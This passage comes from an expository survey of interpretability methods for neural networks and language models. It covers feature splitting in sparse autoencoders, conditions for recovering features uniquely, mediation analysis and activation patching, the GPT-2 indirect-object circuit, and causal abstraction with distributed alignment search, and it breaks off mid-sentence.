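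In GPT-2, however, the shared space has far more than two dimensions. Its effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the layer's, compared with 80 per cent for the stable latents, so knowing this space only slightly narrows down where the unstable features lie. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Splitting and combining features

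Changing an SAE's size also changes its features. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, it was replaced by separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. To test whether larger SAEs only divide up what smaller ones capture, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Many did improve it, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether.

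Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the labels of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. They conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task.

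*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the objective alone can cause splitting. Suppose a network represents base64 text with a unit vector p and adds a perpendicular unit vector q when the text consists of digits. Representing digits with separate latents for p and q incurs a penalty of 2, while a single latent along p + q incurs a penalty of 1.41. The general latent, p, therefore stays off for digits. Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary no latent is active only when another is, so the dictionary can't contain both a general latent and a special case of it. Splitting is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a general base64 feature.

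Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs are more consistent than this suggests. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises data with perpendicular directions.

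They also predicted that general features lost to splitting would return in still larger SAEs, and found cases where this happened, including a latent for words beginning with "a". The temporary loss no longer occurred when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, so overly strict sparsity may have caused it.

This result can be consistent with Dorrell's proof. Dorrell analyses a penalty that falls with every reduction in the code, while Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents, so merging two latents has no benefit unless the limit is too low. The result is also compatible with Leask and colleagues' findings, since a larger SAE can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still add new and composite ones. Matches across sizes are better evidence than a single run, but all the SAEs have the same type of objective, which could distort their latents in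 the same way.

### When theory guarantees recovery

Even with a known dictionary, a sparse code is not always unique. The classical test for uniqueness uses the dictionary's spark, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. The directions in that set sum to zero when each is multiplied by a suitable nonzero weight. If the spark is greater than 2k, an activation vector has at most one code with k or fewer nonzero entries.

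To prove this, suppose two such codes, z and z′, give the same activations, so Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so unless it is zero, some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no such set exists, and the codes must be the same.

The three directions in the earlier example have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three are not. That guarantees a unique code for one active feature but not for two. In d dimensions any d + 1 directions are dependent, so the condition can never guarantee a unique code for more than d/2 active features. The condition also explains the result for the 20 features in a plane, where any three directions are dependent.

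In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) apply the condition to trained classifiers. They assume that sparse hidden variables generate the inputs and that the labels depend on n′ weighted sums of those variables. If the layer has at least n′ dimensions and training reaches the best possible solution, the part of the layer that the classifier reads is a linear function of the hidden variables. If the true weights have a spark greater than 2k, the learned ones do too, so each set of activations corresponds to only one sparse combination of variables.

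With fewer than n′ dimensions, the best solution is generally nonlinear and the guarantee no longer holds. Zhou and Klindt saw this change in small networks with n′ = 8, where a nonlinear encoder did better than a linear one below 8 dimensions and both were almost perfect at 8 or more. The theorem therefore allows more features than dimensions, but only if the layer has at least as many dimensions as the task needs. It also guarantees a unique sparse code once the learned weights are known, but recovering those weights from activations alone requires sufficiently varied data.

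Peng and colleagues make that requirement precise. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most K features, that different sparse combinations produce different activations, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. The true dictionary is then the only one, up to the order of its directions, that can reproduce the activations with that many directions and at most K features per input. Every exact dictionary needs at least K features for some input, and one with fewer directions needs at least 2K. The coloured shapes don't meet these assumptions because red and blue never occur together, which is why the nine-direction dictionary was possible.

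Real SAEs have too few latents to represent every feature, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that such an SAE with m latents still recovers each feature that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as √m. Ignoring constants, that is about 360 features for an SAE with 131,072 latents. In their simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share, so the bound is probably too pessimistic.

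Cui and colleagues studied SAEs trained only to minimise reconstruction error. They showed that when features overlap in opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions are an optimal solution, but the codes can still be wrong. Full recovery is guaranteed only as the features become so rare that almost every input contains at most one. Shi and colleagues point out that such negative results apply to specified models and do not show that every trained dictionary must fail.

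Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a weaker goal that researchers can check without knowing the true features: two training runs should give nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign. They prove that this follows if four conditions hold:

- The reconstruction error is low for almost every input.
- Combinations of directions that occur in the data roughly preserve the length of the code.
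- Features occur in sufficiently varied combinations.
- The strengths of the features also vary enough.

They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders sharing the same dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally well but activate different latents. The same problem appeared on Pythia. Matched directions from two TopK runs had an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 40 per cent of the latents active in either run for a given input were active in both.

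Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the SAE to meet their conditions more closely: they allowed negative codes, added a penalty for directions that are hard to tell apart, and used a five-step encoder. On artificial data, these changes together raised the overlap from 11 to 99.7 per cent. On Pythia, allowing negative codes raised it to 63 per cent, but with all three changes it was only 37.5 per cent, even though that version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower overlap to difficulties in training, not to a limit on what the encoder can compute.

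Another approach is to change the language model. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a model together with its SAE while pushing the decoder directions towards orthogonality, which makes the codes easier to identify. The resulting features belong to the altered model, so researchers would still need to show that the original one had them. Barez and colleagues also note that a latent can have one clear meaning and help reconstruct the activations without being a causally meaningful unit.

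## Causal inference: interventions, mediation and activation patching

To find out whether a latent or other component affects what a model does, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what happens to the output. Causal inference is the study of which conclusions such experiments support.

### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. The cat-and-car network provides an example for each rung, assuming the four photographs are equally common.

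| Rung | Type of question | In the cat-and-car network |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do two things go together? | B is 1 only when both objects are present |
| Intervention | What happens on average if we change one of them? | Holding B at 0 raises the average output from 0.5 to 1 |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened in this particular case? | With B at 0, the photograph of both objects would have given 2 instead of 0 |

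Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. We can't infer from an accurate probe on B what changing B would do, or from an average effect of 0.5 that one photograph changes by 2 and the other three not at all. Drug trials have the same limitation, since a drug that cures some patients and harms as many others can have an average effect of zero.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to a language model that refuses harmful requests. Let h be the activations of one layer. Refusal is associated with h if p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), so that knowing h helps to predict a refusal. In an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(h := h̃), the experimenter sets the activations to h̃ instead of waiting for them to occur, and estimates p(refusal | do(h := h̃)).

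| Finding | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on the layer predicts refusals | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new tricks for getting harmful answers |
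| On one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have produced a refusal | A claim about that one run | The same change would work on other requests |

The probe might also succeed because an earlier layer detects something else about the request, such as violent language, and passes that information both to this layer and, by a separate route, to the output. The probe would then predict refusals from a layer that has no influence on them.

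In medicine nobody can observe the third rung directly, because a patient who took one drug cannot go back and take the other instead. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that networks don't have this problem, since an experimenter can rerun the same sentence under any intervention. But Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Rerunning the prompt seems to settle a claim about a fully specified change to the activations. But to test a claim about what the model would have done had it not recognised the request as harmful, an experimenter must first know which change to the activations corresponds to that.

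Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They sorted the claims mainly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording, not false findings.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

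Mediation analysis asks how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step. In Pearl's example, a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The aspirin is the mediator. In a network, the treatment is a change of input from x to x′, and the mediator is a component whose activation is z(x) on the first input and z(x′) on the second. If y(x, z) is the output when the input is x and the experimenter sets the component to z, the three effects are:

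total effect = y(x′, z(x′)) − y(x, z(x))

direct effect = y(x′, z(x)) − y(x, z(x))

indirect effect = y(x, z(x′)) − y(x, z(x))

The experimenter measures the direct effect by changing the input while holding the component at its old value, and the indirect effect by keeping the original input and setting only the component to the value it takes under the changed input.

Suppose we add a car to the photograph of a lone cat and treat unit B as the mediator. The output falls from 1 to 0, a total effect of −1. If we add the car but hold B at 0, the output is 2, so the direct effect is +1. If we leave the car out but set B to 1, the output is 1 − 2 = −1, so the indirect effect is −2. The total effect is small because the direct and indirect effects partly cancel. They add up to the total here because the output is a weighted sum of A and B, but in a nonlinear network they may not.

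### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models with a study of gender stereotypes in GPT-2. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the ratio

y = p(he) / p(she)

For the nurse, the probabilities were 3.1 and 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They measured each effect as the change in the ratio divided by its starting value, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. For stereotypically male jobs, they put "woman" in the prompt and inverted the ratio. Combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions gave 2,873 prompts.

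The average total effect in the small version of GPT-2 was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the gender bias comes from training. To find where it passes through the model, the researchers left "nurse" in the prompt and set chosen neurons to the values they take when "man" replaces it. Changing about 4 per cent of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

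When Vig and colleagues changed neurons one at a time, the indirect effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112 when they changed all the neurons together. They call this synergy, but part of it may come from their metric, the proportional change in a ratio of two probabilities. That ratio is the exponential of the difference between the two logits, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. Seven neurons that each double the ratio have an effect of 1 each, or 7 in total, but together they multiply it by 128, an effect of 127. Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to the choice of metric, but independent neurons would look synergistic on this one.

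They also studied attention heads, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model might continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". Intervening on ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. Many heads reduced the effect, so some of the other 134 may have been cancelling one another out rather than doing nothing.

### Activation patching

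Most later studies use a form of mediation analysis called activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

1. In the clean run, give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, give it a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
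3. In the patched run, give it the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Paris", then repeat for every other component.

A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The recovered fraction is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the fraction restored is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. In mediation analysis, this fraction is the component's indirect effect divided by the total effect.

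A component that recovers three quarters of the original behavior when patched is not necessarily responsible for three quarters of it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. The model needs both components, but patching the neuron alone restores the answer completely, because its saved value already includes the head's contribution. Patching the head alone has no effect if "Peace" is still corrupted.

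Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and the procedure above denoising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Both tests cover only what differs between the two prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss any that only register that the answer should be a country.

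### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit found this way is described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model gave the correct name, here Mary, a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

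They worked backwards from the output with a finer tool called path patching. Ordinary patching lets a changed activation affect everything downstream. In path patching, the experimenter changes what one head sends to one chosen target and leaves its other connections to later heads as they were. Wang and colleagues took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, looked for heads whose direct path to the logits mattered, then looked for heads that influenced those, and so on. They arrived at 26 attention heads, with three main groups that correspond to three steps:

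1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this on, so that later heads pay less attention to "John" (the S stands for subject).
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To measure faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the sentences with unrelated names. The circuit alone gave a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56.

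Then they removed all the name movers from the model, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over, a case of the self-repair that later studies measured more widely. They therefore added a test of completeness. Remove the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the model M, and compare their logit differences F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

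"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether its circuit was complete by removing a set of the circuit's heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model, then measuring the difference in their performance. In a complete circuit, this difference stays small for every K. The circuit's 26 heads give about 67 million possible sets, so the paper tested only a sample. The difference was small for random sets and whole groups of heads, but a search that picked heads one by one to maximize it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

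A smaller circuit that left out both the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer came within 0.1 of the full model. It was more faithful than the circuit Wang and colleagues preferred, but random deletions quickly showed that it was incomplete. The search for bad cases found similarly large failures in both circuits.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it more likely to choose the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, the model assigned a higher probability to the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this attack without the circuit. Their analysis also left out the MLPs (the layers between the attention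 layers), although the model fails at the task when all the MLPs after the first are removed.

This backward search takes a lot of human effort. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates it. The algorithm starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, keeps those that matter, and repeats the process on the components they come from.

### Choices that change the result

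Zhang and Nanda found that activation patching can lead to different conclusions depending on how the prompt is corrupted and how the patch is scored. One way to corrupt "The Eiffel Tower is in" is to add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Eiffel Tower". Another is to swap in a similar phrase, such as "The Colosseum". An influential earlier study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-middle layers, with a clear peak in the effect of patching around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda swapped phrases instead, the peak hardly stood out; noise made it two to five times higher. The earlier study had also patched several layers at once, which exaggerates a peak further. Patching five adjacent layers together had 1.75 times the summed effect of patching them individually.

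On the indirect-object task, noise and name swaps singled out different heads, and noise made one of the duplicate-token heads look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing the information. In clean runs, the name movers gave 58 per cent of their attention to the correct name, and swapping the names kept this pattern with the roles reversed. Under noise, they gave 26 per cent to one name and 21 per cent to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only about half the logit difference after noise, but all of it after a swap. This is good evidence on one task, though Zhang and Nanda call it tentative.

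The choice of metric has a simpler effect. In the corrupted runs with swapped names, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03. A head that works against that answer can therefore lower its probability by at most 0.03, which is barely distinguishable from ordinary variation, and this metric missed one of the two such heads. The logit difference has no lower bound, and using it revealed both. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps and logit differences, but this combination found only one of the three name movers when the swap changed the second mention of the subject. Changing the two names where they first appear revealed all three.

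### Two sufficient pathways

Philosophers of causation have long argued about cases of overdetermination. Mueller (2024) retells one in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock broke the bottle. An experimenter who ablates one component of a network at a time can likewise wrongly conclude that neither of two redundant components causes a behavior.

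*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the smallest possible network of this kind. The input X is 0 or 1, and it is 1 with probability p. Two units each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

There are four candidate circuits: neither unit, A alone, B alone, or both. Running a circuit means setting every unit outside it to 0. With A alone, the output is A, which equals X, so the circuit is always right. The same holds for B alone and for both together. The empty circuit is wrong whenever X is 1. The other three all have zero error, so faithfulness cannot distinguish between them, however many inputs are tested.

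The usual tiebreaker is to prefer the smallest circuit. Here it makes the result worse, because it eliminates the only circuit that includes both pathways and leaves A alone tied with B alone. No other rule that treats the two units the same way can break this tie, because swapping their names leaves the network unchanged.

An experimenter can break the tie by setting the value of a single unit and checking which circuit predicts the result. A circuit that leaves out that unit predicts no effect.

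| Experiment | Network | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Switching A on rules out the circuit with B alone, and switching B on rules out the circuit with A alone. Only the circuit with both units passes every test. The last row shows that an ablation can also rule out a circuit. Setting A to 0 doesn't change the network's output, but it would make the circuit with A alone output 0, so that circuit is wrong. Without this comparison, the unchanged output could be mistaken for evidence that A is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues' completeness test likewise compares the network and the circuit under the same ablation.

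Switching A on when X is 0 amounts to denoising, and switching it off when X is 1 amounts to noising. Heimersheim and Nanda compare denoising and noising for a component that needs both of its inputs and for one that needs at least one.

| Output requires | Denoising one unit | Noising one unit |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | no effect | effect |
| either A or B | effect | no effect |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, observe that most circuit searches use only noising and so miss part of any "either" arrangement. They search with both noising and denoising and compare the results. Connections that only noising detects belong to "both" arrangements, connections that only denoising detects belong to "either" arrangements, and connections that both detect have additive effects. In language models, the "either" arrangements typically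 linked backup paths for the same function. The two searches must be comparably sensitive, or some additive connections end up in the wrong group.

It is unclear how often two components of a real model are identical copies. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with the same effect usually add to each other, so removing one still makes a visible difference. Backup heads are a different case, which philosophers call preemption, as when Suzy's rock arrives first but Billy's would otherwise have had the same effect. An experimenter can find these by removing the first cause and looking again, as Wang and colleagues did. Truly simultaneous causes offer no such clue about where to look, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the pathways.

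According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for a circuit would show that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A circuit with a redundant partner would fail this demanding standard, since ablating it alone would not destroy the behaviour.

### What intervention evidence leaves out

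A component's indirect effect has only one correct value for a given model, set of prompts and intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contrasts this with the conclusion researchers often draw from it, that the mechanism is located in that component. In the two-pathway network, switching on either A or B has the largest possible effect.

Measuring only effects on the output can also miss intermediate steps. In another example Mueller borrows from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output would drop the boulder and leave the ducking unexplained. Mueller found something similar in a published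 circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small language model, where a feature for "next item in the sequence" appeared in the third layer with nothing leading into it. By measuring effects on that feature instead of on the output, Mueller found a chain from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number lists to detectors of increasing sequences. Keeping every such local link would make the circuit too big to read, so researchers have to choose which ones to leave out.

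An intervention may also work for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often push activations outside the range that normal inputs produce, where they can trigger pathways that the model never otherwise uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect this. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that were inactive on the normal test prompts, so they knew which successful interventions depended on a planted pathway. Checks for whether the patched activation itself looked unusual did not reliably help, and on one task several did worse than chance. A better test was to hold later units within their normal ranges and see whether the effect disappeared. This worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual units out of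 range, but poorly when each unit stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, although the test can miss abnormal combinations of normal values. But when Liu and Chen searched Qwen2.5-7B for an effective direction, excluding those that normally carry the information, about 30 per cent of the successes on a grammar task depended on abnormal activity.

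Wang and colleagues needed more than patching to learn what the attention heads they studied do. They looked at where some of these heads attend and checked what they write before calling them name movers. Given a name to attend to, each name mover put it among the model's top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

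## Causal inference: testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Activation patching can show that a component affects a network's answer, but many different calculations could use the same component. Causal abstraction is a stricter test. A researcher writes down an algorithm, proposes where the network stores each of its intermediate values, and checks whether swapping one of those values has the same effect on the network's output as on the algorithm's.

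### Swapping an intermediate value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it does this in two steps:

S = a + b, then output = S + c

The test needs two inputs, a base and a source. For the base (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the algorithm on the base but replace S with its value from the source, the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

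To do the same in the network, we replace the activation of the component we think holds S with its activation from the source. Researchers in this tradition call this an interchange intervention. In an ordinary patching study, we would look for any change from 6, but here the output has to be 12.

Even 12 leaves some alternatives open, as a second source shows.

| What the component really holds | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (4, 6, 1) |
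|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 8 |
| a + c | 12 | 7 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| the final total | 15 | 11 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Swapping from the first source gives the same result whichever pair of numbers the component adds, because each number in that source is 3 larger than in the base. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the component held b + c, the outputs would match for the first source but not the second, giving an accuracy of 50 per cent.

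The formal definition comes from Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*. It uses a map τ that translates each state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, generalise the idea and express the central condition as an equation. For every intervention I on the network with a counterpart ω(I) in the algorithm,

τ(network after I) = algorithm after ω(I)

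For a network to implement an algorithm, intervening in the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out several versions of this standard. A strict version requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own set of neurons, shared with no other variable, and the match to hold for every possible intervention on the algorithm. In practice, researchers swap in only values that some input produces and compare only the outputs. Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange-intervention accuracy therefore falls short of the theory that inspired it, which also requires an account of everything the explanation leaves out.

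### Learning where to make the swap

A network may not keep S in any single neuron. Suppose the adding network has two hidden units:

h₁ = a + b + c, h₂ = a + b − c, output = h₁

The base gives (6, 0) and the source gives (15, 3). Swapping the first unit produces 15 and swapping the second produces 6, so neither unit holds S. But h₁ + h₂ is always 2S, so S lies along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. We can swap only the part of the activation that lies along v:

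h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v = (6, 0) + (6, 6) = (12, 6)

The output is now 12, as the algorithm requires. The value of c is still 3, since (12 − 6)/2 = 3.

In a large layer nobody can find such a direction by inspection. Distributed alignment search, a method from 2023, learns it:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many dimensions the variable may occupy.
2. Rotate the layer's axes, starting from an arbitrary rotation.
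3. In the rotated coordinates, replace the chosen dimensions with their values from the source, then rotate back and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's and adjust the rotation to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights alone.
5. After many repetitions, measure accuracy on swaps that played no part in training.

The standard test case is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, two triangles followed by a triangle and a square gives "false". The obvious algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) recalls that a simple network carried out this algorithm exactly, but only along learned directions, so a search of single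 neurons would have missed it. The paper also cites accuracies of around 85 per cent for a simple reasoning task in the language model Alpaca, even on inputs unlike those used to learn the alignment.

### One framework for many methods

Geiger and colleagues argue that causal abstraction can be a common language for interpretability. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, note that any program can be represented as a causal model, so many methods can be recast as tests of some algorithm, often a very small one. In Geiger and colleagues' scheme, mediation analysis tests a chain of three variables, from input to mediator to output. Ablation also involves three variables, but two of them feed into the third. Their list of methods also includes path patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders, concept erasure (such as amnesic probing) and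 activation steering, in which researchers push activations along a direction to change behaviour. A probe alone does not intervene, but it can supply a direction to swap.

The framework lets us compare claims that would otherwise use the same words for different things. A successful patch supports a model in which something at the patched location mediates the output. The two-step adding algorithm is a much more detailed claim, because it also specifies the mediator's value and how the network combines it with c. Researchers can also report partial success, such as an algorithm accounting for 85 per cent of swaps, instead of calling the algorithm right or wrong.

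Even with a common language, researchers still have to choose an algorithm to test. Méloux and colleagues observe that there is no systematic way to choose candidates, and that researchers have proposed a few by hand. A common language also doesn't determine how freely researchers may match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network, and the main objections to the approach concern that freedom.

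### Directions that work through dormant pathways

A learned direction can pass the test by opening a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is called causally disconnected. The second unit could change the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Only the third unit transmits information from the input to the output.

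Let x be 1 in the base and 5 in the source. Swapping the first unit leaves the output at 1, and so does swapping the second. But swapping along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives

h_new = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The disconnected unit's activation differs between the two inputs, and the intervention transfers that difference to the dormant unit, which can change the output. The swap therefore works perfectly along a direction that the network does not normally use.

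Real models have enough disconnected dimensions for this to happen. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 internal activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues returned to the indirect-object task, where one group of heads signals the position of the repeated name to the name movers. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this signal in two places between those groups of heads, an MLP layer that seemed to contribute almost nothing to the task and the model's running total. They mainly measured the percentage of the logit difference between the two names that a patch removed. When this is above 100 per cent, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

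| Patched activation | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer removed nearly half the logit difference, yet patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, lost much less of its effect, so the method can find a faithful representation when applied in the right place.

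Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they patched facts, such as the city a landmark is in. They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

Wu and colleagues object to calling these results illusions. They argue that the test would reject even the third unit of the copying network, the one that carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along the remainder alone gives 1.8 instead of 5.

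That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its short length. Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line that the remainder spans, which rescales it to length 1, and the output is then 5. The misleading direction also has a remainder along (0, 2, 1), and it gives 5 as well, so the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network with a single output number. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this small network, since rotating the hidden layer turns each kind of direction into the other. They think this is much less plausible in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

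Wu and colleagues also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Because the model gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right, they regard a swap that flips 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate a patch's effect, since lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent removes half the logit difference without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often share one signal, and that if patching each of three components removed half the difference, patching all three would flip the answer. I would not settle this disagreement by choosing one measure over the other.

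The low flip rate shows that the MLP direction is weak on its own. But removing the disconnected part of the direction also removes most of its effect, which is evidence about the route that effect takes, whichever measure we use.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Any direction that makes the model return the source's answer would pass this test, so passing is weak evidence of how the model stores facts in general. Wu and colleagues recommend learning the direction from many examples and testing it on others.

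The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they got 70 per cent accuracy in the running total and 4 per cent in the MLP layer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also listed as an author on the later conference version of the original paper. Méloux and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to different goals. A direction that reliably controls the output is useful for control even if the model doesn't normally use it, but the MLP direction is the wrong explanation of how GPT-2 passes on the position of a name.

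### Maps that fit a random network

Distributed alignment search rotates a layer's axes, so it assumes that each variable lies along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, and proved that it can then match any algorithm to any network under five assumptions:

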